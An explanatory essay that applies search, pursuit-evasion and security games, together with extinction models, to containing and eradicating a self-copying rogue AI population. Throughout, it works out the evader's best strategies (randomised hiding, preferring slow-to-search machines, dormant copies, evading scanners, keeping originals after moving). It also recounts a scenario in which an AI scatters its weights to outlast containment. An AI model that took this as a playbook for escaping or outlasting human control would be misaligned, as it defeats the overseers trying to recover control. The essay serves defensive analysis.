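# Pursuit–evasion and search games as models of containing a strategic rogue AI population

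## What does a game add to a model of extinction?

Search games and pursuit–evasion games are part of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. In these games, one side searches for or chases another, which tries to avoid capture. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who had worked on missile guidance at the RAND Corporation, developed much of the early theory in a 1965 book. A newer possible application is removing AI systems that have escaped human control and keep copying themselves.

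A *rogue AI population* is a set of running or stored copies of AI systems that are outside anyone's control and can make more copies. A *copy* is one instance of the AI together with what it needs to run, and a *dormant copy* is stored but not running. *Containment* stops the population from spreading or acting. *Eradication* leaves no copy that could restart the population.

The difference between the last two matters in practice. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a framework for responding to such events that splits the response in much the same way, though he calls the second step "threat neutralization". He argues that if defenders reconnect the networks while copies survive, they are roughly back where they began. One of his scenarios is a swarm of modestly capable agents that are hard to eradicate because they replicate, adapt and are spread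 over cloud servers and consumer devices. In another, an AI splits its weights (the numbers that training produces, without which it cannot run) across many home devices before containment begins. It leaves behind a small program that follows the news and reassembles the system once the emergency measures relax. The scenario is hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher concedes that such a restart might be slow and need excessive computation. But the AI in it survives because it worked out beforehand what the defenders would do, and standard mathematical models of extinction don't include that kind of anticipation.

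### Extinction at fixed rates

The simplest model of a population that may die out is the linear birth–death process. *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (Bansaye and Méléard, 2015) defines it by the rate b at which each copy makes another and the rate d at which each copy disappears. A population of i copies then gains one at rate b·i and loses one at rate d·i. If b = 0.2 per day, a copy makes a new one every five days on average.

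Starting from N copies, the expected number after time t is N·e^((b−d)t) (Sagitov and Shaimerdenova, 2012, *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition*). If d exceeds b, the population is *subcritical* and extinction is certain, though it may take a while. Extinction is also certain when the rates are equal, but the expected time to extinction is then infinite.

When b exceeds d the expected number grows exponentially, and yet the population can still die of bad luck while it is small. Let q be the chance that the line of descent from one copy eventually ends. The first thing to happen to that copy is either its removal, with probability d/(b+d), or the making of a second copy, with probability b/(b+d). In the second case two lines exist and both have to end, which has probability q². So

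q = d/(b+d) + (b/(b+d))·q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and the smaller one is correct when b exceeds d. Since the lines are independent, N copies all die out with probability (d/b)^N.

If b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, a single copy has an even chance of eventually leaving no descendants. For five copies the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and for ten it is about one in a thousand. When a single copy's line dies out, it usually does so early. A formula for one founder in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) gives a 39% chance of extinction within ten days at these rates, so the time after that adds only 11 percentage points.

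If the removal rate d rises to 0.19, just below the threshold b = 0.2, ten copies die out with probability 60%, but a hundred copies do so with probability 0.6%. If d reaches 0.2, both populations are certain to die out. A defender who does not know how many copies exist should therefore care a great deal about whether the removal rate reaches the threshold, and should not rely on chance extinction below it.

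Sagitov and Shaimerdenova call the model's lack of any limit on growth a major weakness. They add deaths from competition, so that the population levels off around a ceiling. Extinction then becomes certain even when b exceeds d, but it can take a very long time. For b = 0.2, d = 0.1 and a ceiling of about 100 copies, their approximation gives an expected time to extinction of the order of 10¹⁴ days.

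Evolutionary rescue theory drops the assumption that all individuals are alike. *Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) defines rescue as genetic adaptation that lets a population under environmental stress recover where it would otherwise have gone extinct. The same process can save a threatened species or make a course of antibiotics fail. In the model in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014), the environment worsens once, abruptly, and then stays constant. The common type declines by a fixed fraction each generation, while a rare variant that can grow is either present from the start or arises by mutation at a constant rate. If the variant escapes early loss, the total population falls and then grows again. The setup of both this theory and the plain birth–death model implies that the population does not foresee the defender's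 moves. Even in medicine, where a doctor sets the dose, the bacteria do not anticipate the treatment.

A population of AI copies might read or guess the searchers' plan. In that case d is no longer a constant, because it depends on where the copies chose to be when the searchers came. That choice depends on where the copies expected a search, which depends in turn on what the searchers expected the copies to do. Game theory is designed to resolve this kind of regress.

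### A game with two hiding places

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff for every combination of actions. With invented numbers, suppose one copy of the AI, the evader, must spend the night either in a data centre or on somebody's home device, and the defender has the staff for a single sweep. If the copy is in the data centre, a sweep there finds it nine times in ten. If it is on a home device, a sweep of home devices finds it three times in ten. A sweep of the wrong place never finds it. The payoff is the chance that the defender finds the copy. The defender wants this chance to be high and the evader wants it to be low, so this is a game of pure conflict, or *zero-sum game*.

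| | Copy in the data centre | Copy on a home device |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender sweeps the data centre** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Defender sweeps home devices** | 0 | 0.3 |

A defender who always sweeps the data centre, because sweeps work well there, finds nothing once the evader notices. Always sweeping the home devices fails for the same reason. The defender does better with a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the defender sweeps the data centre with probability p and the home devices otherwise, a copy is found with probability 0.9p in the data centre and 0.3(1 − p) on a home device. An evader who knows p will choose the place with the lower risk, so the defender does best to make the two risks equal. This happens at p = 1/4, where both are 0.225. Likewise, if the evader spends a quarter of its nights in the data centre, no defender strategy can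 find it with a probability above 0.225.

So the defender can guarantee at least 0.225, and the evader can hold the defender to at most 0.225. This is the *value* of the game, and a strategy that secures it against any opponent is a *minimax strategy*. The defender sends three quarters of the sweeps to the place where they work worst, because a sensible evader prefers to be there.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet in a zero-sum game between two players with finitely many actions. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, writes this *minimax theorem* as

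max over σ₁ of min over s₂ of u(σ₁, s₂) = min over σ₂ of max over s₁ of u(s₁, σ₂)

where u is the first player's payoff, s stands for a single action and σ for a mixed strategy. Without randomness the equality can fail. In the table above, a defender restricted to fixed plans can guarantee only 0, while an evader restricted in the same way can hold the defender only to 0.3. Finding the best mixture is also cheap when the table is of manageable size: it is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

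A defender who plays the minimax strategy has the same guarantee of 0.225 however intelligent the evader is. But the guarantee depends on the table being complete, so it may not hold if the evader finds a third hiding place that the table doesn't include.

The value of the game can now replace the fixed removal rate d. Suppose the defender sweeps once a day and every copy redraws its hiding place before each sweep, in the proportions just worked out. Each sweep then removes any given copy with probability 0.225, which corresponds to a d of about 0.255 per day. With b = 0.2, the population is subcritical. If the defender sweeps only every second day, d drops to about 0.127 and the population grows. A defender who measured d while all the copies sat unsuspecting in the data centre would have found a rate of 2.3 per day, more than eleven times b, and concluded that the problem was solved, but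 the rate would have fallen to zero when the copies moved. These figures come from an invented table, and the calculation ignores that a hidden copy may also replicate more slowly. They still show how the game changes the extinction model, by making d depend on both sides' strategies instead of fixing it in advance.

### Moving first in public

In the table, each side chose without seeing the other's choice. Real defenders often cannot hide their choices, because patrols are visible and policies get published. In a *Stackelberg game*, which goes back to Heinrich von Stackelberg's work in 1934, a leader commits to a course of action, and a follower sees the commitment and then responds.

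In a game of pure conflict, the defender loses nothing by publishing the right mixed strategy. An evader who reads that the defender sweeps the data centre one night in four still faces 0.225 in both places. Conitzer points out that, by the minimax theorem, committing to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts. Publishing tonight's draw would hurt the defender, because the evader would go to the other place. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) makes the same distinction between the classical follower, who observes the leader's actual move, and a follower who knows only the probabilities. An AI that had broken into the defender's scheduling system would be a classical follower, and randomising would be useless against it.

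When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, moving first can be an advantage. In Conitzer's example, the leader chooses up or down and the follower chooses left or right. Up gives the leader 1 if the follower goes left and 3 if the follower goes right, while down gives her 0 or 2. The follower gets 1 for matching up with left or down with right, and 0 otherwise. If both move at once, the leader plays up because it is better for her whatever the follower does, so the follower goes left and the leader gets 1. If she can commit to down first, the follower goes right and she gets 2. If she instead commits to playing down with probability 0.51 and up with probability 0.49, right is still the follower's better reply, and she gets 2.49 on average. Her average approaches 2.5 as the two probabilities approach one half.

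At exactly even odds, though, the follower is indifferent, and if he goes left the leader's average drops to 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that if one fixes the follower's payoffs and draws the leader's at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is fragile in this way whenever it involves randomness. Leaders can usually protect themselves by shifting the odds slightly and accepting a slightly lower average, but this requires knowing what the follower wants, which may be what defenders know least about a rogue AI. The difficulty disappears in pure conflict, because two replies that are equally good for the evader are equally bad for the defender.

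The best-known applications are in physical security. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that helped place police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and another that assigned air marshals to flights. The defender commits to random coverage, and the attacker watches for a while before striking. In a large class of these games, it makes no difference to the defender whether the attacker really watches. If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, the defender's best public commitment is also an equilibrium strategy in the game where both sides move at once.

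That reassurance weakens when the attacker can hit several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues found in their computer experiments that the two recommendations differed in a relatively large number of games in that case. A population of copies would be such an attacker, so whether it has been watching would matter. Applying the result to copies is an analogy from airports that nobody has tested on AI systems.

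### Which game for which question

Security games are about what a defender should guard. Search games are about where to look when one side hides and the other tries to find it, usually as soon as possible. The solution is a random route or a random order of places to search. Pursuit–evasion games on a network are about how many searchers it takes to be sure of a catch, given how fast the evader moves and whether the searchers can see it. Inspection games are about timing. An inspector with a few visits faces a violator who chooses when to break the rule, and the theory covers how to spread the visits over time and how much cheating they prevent.

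These models come from work on submarines, smugglers, arms-control treaties and airports. They usually have one hider or a fixed number of hiders, which do not multiply between moves. The little work that applies them to AI is recent. Gruetzemacher calls even the wider field of managing loss-of-control incidents "nascent", with most of the directly relevant work less than a year old when he wrote. Nobody appears to have fitted such a game to data from a real rogue AI population, so any estimates for one are calculated from assumptions.

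## How long does it take to find one hider?

In the simplest search game, a hider gets into one of n closed boxes, and a searcher opens them one at a time until she finds it. The game is zero-sum, with the expected number of boxes opened as the payoff. For a rogue AI, the boxes could be servers, cloud accounts or home devices, and the hider a single copy of the AI.

Suppose first that there are n boxes and that a look into the right box never fails. If the hider is equally likely to be in any box, the order of the search makes no difference, and the searcher needs (1 + 2 + … + n)/n = (n+1)/2 looks on average. She can guarantee the same average, wherever the hider is, by randomising too. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a method in which she arranges the boxes in a circle, picks a starting box at random and goes round clockwise. Each box is then equally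 likely to come at any point in the search, so the hider gains nothing by preferring one. The value of the game is therefore (n+1)/2, or 50.5 looks for 100 boxes.

A hider with known habits is found much sooner on average. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it is in one of 20 of the 100 boxes, perhaps because copies of this AI usually run on a certain kind of server. Those 20 boxes are equally likely, and so are the other 80. The searcher opens the 20 likely boxes first. If the hider is there, she finds it after 10.5 looks on average. If not, she needs another 40.5 on average, for a total of 60.5. The overall average is 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 60.5 = 20.5 looks, so a strategic hider lasts about two and a half times as long.

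The saving depends on the habit being real. A hider that knows the plan goes to one of the other 80 boxes, where the searcher needs 60.5 looks on average to find it, ten more than if she had ignored the habit. With these numbers, starting with the likely boxes takes fewer looks on average if the chance that the hider follows its habit is more than one in four. Noori (2016) points out in *Adversarial and Stochastic Search for Mobile Targets in Complex Environments* that planning for the worst case can be too conservative when the target is not an adversary. Noori's field experiments used robots to find invasive carp in Minnesota lakes, and carp do not choose where to go based on the search plan.

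Boxes also differ in how long they take to search. If the searcher knows how likely the hider is to be in each box, the best order is by probability divided by search time, highest first. A strategic hider should choose each box with a probability proportional to its search time. If one box takes an hour and another takes nine, the hider picks the slow one 90% of the time and lasts 9.1 hours on average, out of the ten it takes to search both. With two five-hour boxes, it would last only 7.5 hours on average. For the same total search time, a hider benefits from having one box that is much slower to search than the rest, and an hour saved on the slowest search helps the defender most.

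### Looks that can miss

Real searches miss things. Let q be the chance that a look into the right box finds the hider, and let it be the same for every box. Once the searcher has opened every box without success, all of them are equally suspect again and she is back where she began. On average she goes through (1 − q)/q fruitless rounds of n looks each, and then needs (n+1)/2 looks in the round that succeeds. This adds up to

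n/q − (n − 1)/2

which Lidbetter credits to work by William Ruckle in 1991. The hider can do better if it is free to change boxes after every failed look. Its best plan is then to draw a new box at random each time, and the expected number of looks rises to n/q. That result goes back to Norris in 1962, according to Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*. For 100 boxes the two formulas give:

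| Chance that a look into the right box succeeds | Expected looks if the hider stays put | Expected looks if it moves after every look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 150.5 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 950.5 | 1,000 |

Moving nearly doubles the search time when a look always finds a hider who is there, but adds only about 5% when a look succeeds one time in ten. Moving helps the hider by making what the searcher learned from failed looks out of date, and the searcher learns little from a look that would probably have missed anyway. The hider in Norris's game also moves unseen and without penalty. A copy that risks exposure whenever it moves would therefore have little reason to move while the defender's tools are poor.

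All these results assume that repeated looks into the same box succeed or fail independently. That is reasonable for a lookout scanning the sea, who may notice on the second pass what she missed on the first. But scanning software that does not recognise a copy today will probably not recognise it tomorrow, unless the software or the copy changes. A defender using these formulas therefore needs to know why looks fail as well as how often. If q is 0.5 because the scanner recognises half of all disguises, for example, a second round of scanning adds nothing and the expected search time is infinite.

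The game is much harder to solve when q differs from box to box. Bram posed this version in 1963, and exact solutions still exist only for a few special cases. A natural rule for the hider is to choose each box with probability proportional to its search time divided by its q, which leaves the searcher with no preference about where to look first. In the earlier example, the rule again gives probabilities of one quarter for the data centre (q = 0.9) and three quarters for the home device (q = 0.3). This rule is optimal for a hider that redraws its place after every look, and such a hider lasts 4.4 looks on average. Clarkson and Lin prove general bounds, which imply that a hider that stays put lasts between 3.3 and 4.4 looks on average.

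The rule is not always best for a hider that stays put, because the searcher learns from failed looks. Lidbetter gives an example with two boxes, where a look in the correct box succeeds half the time in the first and 15 times in 16 in the second. Under the rule, the hider is in the first box 65% of the time and lasts 2.46 looks on average. Hiding there 79% of the time is optimal and raises the average to 2.49. One failed look in the second box almost rules it out, so the hider should use that box less than under the rule.

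Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook (2021) proved in *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations* that both sides have an optimal strategy in the general game, and that the hider's optimal strategy gives every box a nonzero probability. If the hider never used a box, the searcher would have no reason to open it, and the hider would be safe there forever. So the defender has to keep checking even the places that are easiest to search.

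Clarkson and Lin then built an algorithm that computes optimal play to any desired accuracy. They tested it on thousands of randomly drawn games with two to eight boxes, detection chances between 0.1 and 0.9, and search times between 1 and 5. The simple rule was exactly optimal in only 7% of the five-box games, but for every number of boxes it came within 1.78% of the optimum in 95% of games. So if both sides know the boxes and the detection chances, a hider that can calculate the exact optimum gains very little over one that follows the simple rule.

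A defender may care less about the average search time than about finding the copy before it finishes some task. Clarkson and Lin mention a result by Lin and Singham that, when the hider stays put, a single search strategy is optimal for every deadline. The defender can therefore use it without knowing how much time is left.

### Koopman's formula

Search theory began with targets that made no choices. Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, traces it to *Search and Screening*, a 1946 book in which Bernard Koopman set out methods that the US Navy had developed for hunting German submarines. Koopman assumed that effort φ spent on the place where the target is finds it with probability 1 − e^(−φ). If a searcher moves at speed v, sees everything within a band of width w and has to search an area A, the effort after time t is the area she has swept divided by the whole area. The chance that she has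 found the target is then

P(t) = 1 − e^(−wvt/A)

In each short interval, the searcher sweeps a small piece of the region. If the pieces fall at random, regardless of where she has already searched, each has the same chance of covering the target. The detection rate is therefore constant at wv/A, and the average time to detection is A/(wv).

Koopman's formula assumes that the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a region of known size, that the searcher detects everything inside the band she sweeps and nothing outside it, and that her path crosses itself as often as a random path would. Under these assumptions, she has a 63% chance of having found the target by the time she has swept an area equal to the whole region, counting overlaps. If the target is stationary, a sweep in parallel lanes would be certain to find it by then, and would take half as long on average. The formula therefore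 underestimates how quickly a well-organised searcher can find a stationary target.

Koopman also asked how to divide a fixed amount of effort among places when some are more likely to hold the hider than others. In the example of the 100 boxes, each likely box has a 4% chance of holding the hider and each of the others has a 0.25% chance, a sixteenth as much. Under the best plan, the searcher puts ln 16, or about 2.8, units of effort into each likely box before she searches the rest. By then she has used 55 units and has a 75% chance of having found the hider, compared with 43% if she had spread the same effort evenly over all the boxes. But she has not yet searched the other 80 boxes, so a hider that knew the plan would hide in one of them.

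The Navy could tolerate this risk. Hohzaki explains that success against submarines used to depend mainly on the search plan, because submarines were less mobile than the forces hunting them. As submarines became more mobile, researchers increasingly modeled the search as a game against an opponent who chooses its movements.

### A searcher who has to travel

In the box game the searcher can jump from any box to any other. In 1979 Shmuel Gal analysed a game in which she has to travel along a network of total length L, such as a system of roads. The hider picks any point on the network and stays there. The searcher starts from a known point and moves at speed 1.

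If the searcher can tour the whole network and return to the start without using any road twice, the value is L/2. She flips a coin to choose her direction. A hider that she would reach after a distance x in one direction is L − x away in the other, so the average is L/2 wherever it hides. The hider can guarantee an average of at least L/2 by choosing a point uniformly at random, because by time t the searcher has covered at most a fraction t/L of the network. This hiding strategy gives the same guarantee on any network, which is why *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks* (2025) gives L/2 as the lowest possible value.

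On a tree, a network without loops, the value is L. In a star, for example, k roads of length 1 all start at the centre, where the searcher begins. The hider goes to the far end of a random road. The searcher reaches the first end at time 1, but then has to come back, so she reaches the others at times 3, 5 and so on up to 2k − 1. The average is k, the total length. Dead ends double the average time because she walks almost every road twice.

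All other networks have values in between, and *Search for an Immobile Hider on a Stochastic Network* (2019) notes that the value is below L whenever the network is not a tree. The searcher can still use the coin-flip strategy on these networks by taking the shortest closed tour that covers every road, called a Chinese postman tour. According to *On the Approximation Ratio of the Random Chinese Postman Tour* (2015), this strategy is optimal exactly when the network consists of parts that she can tour without repeating a road, connected in a tree-like way.

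Even on very simple networks, the coin flip may not be the searcher's best plan. If three equally long roads with total length L connect the same two points, the shortest closed tour has length 4L/3, so the coin flip guarantees an average search time of at most 2L/3. The searcher can do somewhat better with a more complicated plan. *Constant Factor Approximate Solutions for Expanding Search on General Networks* (2016) credits the solution of this case, and of any odd number of equal roads, to Pavlovic in 1993.

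### The princess and the monster

Isaacs posed the best-known search game with a moving hider in his 1965 book. A monster searches for a princess in a dark room. Both know where the walls are, but neither can see the other. The monster moves at a known speed, and the princess may move as she likes. He catches her as soon as the distance between them falls to the capture radius, which is small compared with the room. The problem is to find how long she can expect to avoid capture.

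The question stayed open until the late 1970s. Hohzaki reports that Gal and Fitzgerald answered it in 1979 for convex rooms, which have no corners that jut inwards. As the capture radius r shrinks, the value of the game approaches A/(2rv), where A is the room's area and v is the monster's speed. For a room of 100 by 100 metres, a capture radius of one metre and a monster that walks one metre per second, this is 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

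In Gal's solution, the princess goes to a random point in the room and stands still for a while, then goes to another random point, chosen independently of the first, and waits again. If she waited too long, she would be little better than a stationary hider, and the monster could sweep the room strip by strip without covering any ground twice. If she hardly waited at all, she would spend her time running through the dark and would come within the monster's reach more often. The wait should therefore be long compared with the time it takes to cross the room but short compared with the time it takes to sweep it. In the example, crossing takes about 100 seconds and sweeping about 5,000, so a wide range of waits would work, but a large capture radius would shorten the sweep and narrow that range.

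The monster divides the room into many narrow rectangles. He picks one at random, sweeps it, and after some time picks another, independently of the last. The princess cannot work out which parts of the room are safe because his choices are random, and sweeping each rectangle methodically keeps him from wasting much time on ground he has just covered.

Suppose the princess has to stay where she is. She can pick her spot uniformly at random. The monster uncovers new ground at a rate of at most 2rv, so his chance of having found her by time t is at most about 2rvt/A, and she lasts at least A/(4rv) on average. If r is small, the monster can nearly match this bound by planning a closed tour that covers the room with very little overlap and flipping a coin for the direction, as on the road network. So a stationary princess lasts about 42 minutes in the example, and being able to move doubles her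 time, as it does in the box game with perfect looks.

Koopman's formula also predicts 83 minutes for the princess, because the monster sweeps a band of width w = 2r, which makes A/(wv) equal to A/(2rv). Koopman assumed that the searcher wanders at random and the target does not react, yet the average time is the same when both sides play as well as they can. Each time the princess settles in a new place, what the monster has learned goes out of date, so on average it does no better than a random searcher. This partly justifies the constant removal rate in the extinction models, provided that the rate is the one that results from good play on both sides.

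The doubling applies to large rooms and small capture radii, and even very simple spaces can behave differently. *The “Princess and Monster” game on an interval* deals with two players who move at speed 1 on a line segment of length 2. Hohzaki gives the game's value as between 15/11 (about 1.36) and 13/9 (about 1.44), so the monster can do better than walking from a random end to the other, which gives 1.5. Researchers had apparently assumed that this strategy was optimal and the game trivial. Among networks, only the circle had a complete solution.

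In a related game on graphs, a hunter moves along the links between nodes while a rabbit can jump to any node. *A Property of Random Walks on a Cycle Graph* (2015) cites a result that, when both play well, the expected capture time is on the order of n·log(D), where n is the number of nodes and D is the greatest distance, in steps, between any two of them. A hunter who could also jump would need about n turns, so having to travel lengthens the search by a factor that grows only slowly with the size of the graph.

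### From rooms to computers

The closest counterpart to the area of the room is the number of machines where a copy could run. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are a million such machines, the defender checks 10,000 a day, and a check of the right machine succeeds half the time. A copy that keeps moving at random then survives 200 days on average, so the removal rate d is 0.005 per day. In the earlier examples, each copy made another at a rate of 0.2 per day, and the defender would need 400,000 checks a day to match that rate.

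The number of machines can grow, whereas a room stays the same size. A copy might rent another account or break into another computer, and the defender may have no complete list of places to check. Each new hiding place adds to the search time in every one of these games. This probably matters more than how well the hider randomises, because moving perfectly at most doubles the search time compared with staying in a random box, while having ten times as many boxes makes the search about ten times as long.

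The players' speeds in the game correspond only imperfectly to speeds in the AI case. The searcher's speed is the number of checks she makes per day. Unlike the monster, she can be in many places at once, so ten teams with separate lists can do the work in about a tenth of the time. The hider's speed depends on how fast it can send its weights. If the weights take up a terabyte and the connection carries a gigabit per second, a move takes more than two hours. The move also produces traffic that a defender might notice, whereas the princess moves silently.

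The capture radius translates less well, because there is no useful notion of nearness between computers. A searcher who finds nothing on one machine learns little about the machine with the next address, and does not have to pass through one to reach the other. The radius could be compared to the number of machines that a single check covers, which may be large if a cloud provider searches all its customers' accounts at once. But the narrow rectangles, tours and dead ends have no obvious equivalent, so the plain box game is usually the better model. An exception might be an investigator who follows logs from one compromised machine to the next, since she has to travel along links and may have to turn back.

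The assumption that the room is dark could also fail in either direction. Searchers may get tips, such as an unexplained bill for computing time, and a copy may be able to see which machines the defender has already checked. Alan Washburn's early paper *Search-Evasion Game in a Fixed Region* solves a game of the second kind, in which the evader knows the location of all past traps but cannot leave the region.

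Finding a copy also doesn't guarantee removing it. Clarkson and Lin describe a family of predator–prey games in which the predator always sees the prey when it looks in the right place, but the prey may still escape and hide somewhere else. An AI that notices the search in time could do the same. Unlike the princess or the prey, it could also remain in its old location after escaping, because software moves by copying itself to a new machine and then deleting the original, and it can skip the deletion.

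## How long does it take to find the last copy?

A defender must find every copy to eradicate a population, so the time she needs depends on how long the last copy survives. In a large population, that copy survives much longer than the average one.

Suppose there are N copies, none of them makes new ones, and the defender finds each one independently of the others at a detection rate of λ per day. The average copy then lasts 1/λ days. While all N copies remain, finds come at a total rate of Nλ, so the first takes 1/(Nλ) days on average. The next takes 1/((N−1)λ), and so on down to the last copy, which takes another 1/λ by itself. The total is

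E[T] = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/λ = H_N/λ

where H_N, the Nth harmonic number, is close to ln N + 0.577 when N is large.

With 1,000 copies and λ = 0.1, the average copy lasts ten days and the last one lasts about 75 days. On average, the defender finds half of the copies in the first week and 990 of them in 46 days, then needs another 29 days to find the last ten. The total time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a million copies would take 144 days, less than twice as long as a thousand.

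Differences between copies matter much more. Suppose ten of the 1,000 copies are ten times harder to find, with λ = 0.01. Finding all ten takes H₁₀/0.01 days, or about 293, and by then the other 990 are almost certainly gone. The average detection rate has dropped by less than 1%, from 0.1 to 0.0991, but eradication takes nearly four times as long. The defender would have trouble noticing this early on, because in the first thirty days she would expect to find about 941 of the easy copies and only two or three of the hard ones.

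She also cannot see when the last copy is gone. A copy with a detection rate of 0.1 per day has a 5% chance of staying hidden through thirty days of searching, so a month without finds is fairly good evidence that no such copy remains. For a copy with a rate of 0.01 the chance is 74%, so a month without finds is very weak evidence. If a dormant copy sits on a disk that nobody will ever check, its detection rate is zero and the expected time to eradication is infinite.

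### Copies that make new copies

In a subcritical population, where the removal rate d exceeds the copying rate b, new copies delay extinction by replacing some of those the defender removes.

To estimate how long this takes, follow the descendants of each original copy separately. After time t, one original has e^(−(d−b)t) living descendants on average. Most originals have none by then, and those that still have any have about d/(d−b) of them. The chance that one original still has living descendants is therefore about (1 − b/d)·e^(−(d−b)t). The population is extinct when this is true of none of the N originals. Mehri (2026), in *Extinction Time Estimate for Subcritical (Binary) Homogeneous Crump-Mode-Jagers Processes*, proves that for large N the extinction time, suitably scaled, follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often describes the largest of many random quantities.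 Its mean gives

E[T] ≈ (ln(N(1 − b/d)) + 0.577)/(d − b)

For N = 1,000, b = 0.05 and d = 0.1, eradication takes about 136 days. Removing 900 of the copies on the first day would save only 46 days, whereas raising d to 0.15 would cut the total to about 71 days. In this model, a lasting increase in the removal rate shortens eradication more than a large early removal does.

The time grows quickly as b approaches d:

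| Copying rate b per day | Expected time to eradicate 1,000 copies at d = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75 days |
| 0.05 | 136 days |
| 0.08 | 294 days |
| 0.09 | 518 days |
| 0.099 | about 2,900 days |
| 0.1 | infinite |

The expected time is infinite at b = d because the chance that one original still has descendants falls too slowly, only as 1/(bt). Half of all such populations would last longer than about 40 years. If a defender pushes d just above b, the population will eventually die out, but this may take longer than her lifetime.

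Crowding can shorten the wait. Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013), in *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*, analyse an infection that spreads more slowly as it runs out of uninfected hosts. Near the threshold, the expected extinction time of a large outbreak grows almost to the order of the square root of the number of hosts. With a million hosts, that is on the order of a thousand average lifetimes, whereas a million copies without crowding would typically last over a million lifetimes at b = d. Copies that compete for a limited number of machines might resemble the infection, but only if they fill a large share of the machines.

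The table also assumes that all copies are equally easy to find. Mehri's theorem covers much more general lifetimes, including a population in which each copy has a 1% chance of landing somewhere hard to search. Suppose b is again 0.05, and the defender finds copies in ordinary places at a rate of 0.1 a day and copies in hard places at 0.01. Copies in the hard places keep producing new ones in ordinary places, so the population eventually shrinks by only about 0.9% a day instead of 5%, and 1,000 copies take about 410 days to eradicate instead of 136. If copies in the hard places lasted 1,010 days or more on average, the population would not be subcritical, even though the other 99% of copies would last only ten days on average.

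In that calculation, a copy in a hard place usually has descendants in ordinary ones. The defender does worse if the descendants are in hard places too. With b = 0.05 and d = 0.01, ten such copies would grow exponentially, and the chance that all their lines die out is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. This assumes that being hard to find doesn't slow their copying, though it may well do so.

### Searching for several hidden objects

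The detection rate in these formulas is a given number, as if the copies had not chosen their hiding places. Lidbetter and Lin (2017), in *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations*, study a game in which they do choose. A hider distributes k objects among n boxes, with as many in one box as it likes. Each time the searcher opens a box, she either finds one object, without learning whether there are more, or learns that the box is empty. The payoff is the number of looks she needs to find all k. The value of the game is

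(n + k)·k/(k + 1)

With 100 boxes, finding every object takes 50.5 looks on average if there is one, 68 if there are two and 100 if there are ten. If the searcher didn't know how many there were, she would have to continue until she had seen every box empty, which takes n + k looks, or 110 with ten objects. Knowing the number therefore saves her half the work when there is one object but only an eleventh when there are ten. The defender against a rogue AI probably won't know the number of copies. If the formula carries over, this adds little searching when the population is large, but she can't be confident that she has found the last copy until she has searched everywhere.

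If the objects stay put and the searcher never misreads a box, one complete sweep finds them all. The search time therefore has an upper limit, unlike in the harmonic formula. The long wait for the last copy comes from copies that move or that searches can miss, because the searcher then has to keep returning to places she has already checked.

The hider's best plan is to give every possible distribution of the objects the same probability. With two objects and two boxes, there are three distributions, each with probability one third: both objects in the first box, both in the second, or one in each. If the hider instead placed each object independently at random, it would split them half of the time. Under the optimal plan, whatever the searcher finds or fails to find, every distribution of the remaining objects among the boxes that may still contain any is equally likely, so her discoveries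 never help her choose where to look next.

The searcher's best plan is less obvious. Suppose there are two boxes and two objects, and both objects are in one box. If she chooses at random each time among the boxes that might still hold something, she needs 2.75 looks on average. If she picks only the first box at random, and then returns with probability 2/3 to a box where she has just found an object, the average is 2.67 however the objects are hidden.

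As with a single object, the hider favours boxes that are slow to search. For two boxes, Lidbetter and Lin's solution implies that if the quick box takes less than about 62% as long to search as the slow one, the hider should put all but one of its objects in the slow box and randomise only where the last one goes. The problem is already difficult with three boxes. *An Exact Solution of the Two-Ball Multi-Look Search Game with Three Boxes* (2026) solves the case of two objects and unequal search times, which required reducing 72 elementary search plans to 42 distinct patterns. An exact solution for thousands of copies on many kinds of machines is therefore unlikely.

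### Caching games

In a *caching game*, the searcher has a limited budget and wins only if she finds every hidden object. Steve Alpern, Robbert Fokkink and their co-authors introduced such games with squirrels in mind, because other animals may steal the nuts that squirrels bury. In their version, the hider buries objects in holes and can dig no more than one metre in total. The searcher also has a fixed total depth she can dig.

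Even small cases of this game are hard to solve. *The solution to an open problem for a caching game* (Csóka and Lidbetter, 2015) finishes solving the case of two objects and four holes. Endre Csóka also showed that, contrary to intuition, the hider does not always do best by putting its objects as deep as it can.

Pálvölgyi (2017), in *All or Nothing Caching Games with Bounded Queries*, studies a simpler version with boxes. The searcher names k boxes at a time. If there is an object in any of them, the hider has to hand one over, and if there is none, she loses at once. This rule would suit a defender whose first failed raid alerts the remaining copies, which then flee. If the number of boxes n is large enough, she finds all d objects with probability

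k^d / C(n + d − 1, d)

where C(n + d − 1, d) is the number of ways of distributing d identical objects among n boxes. If the hider picks one of these ways at random, any fixed plan of the searcher's can succeed against at most k^d of them. With ten boxes and three named at a time, her chance is 30% for one object, 16% for two and 12% for three. Zólomy, Jánosik and colleagues (2023), in *Caching and Accumulation Games*, showed that ten boxes are enough for the formula to hold in these cases.

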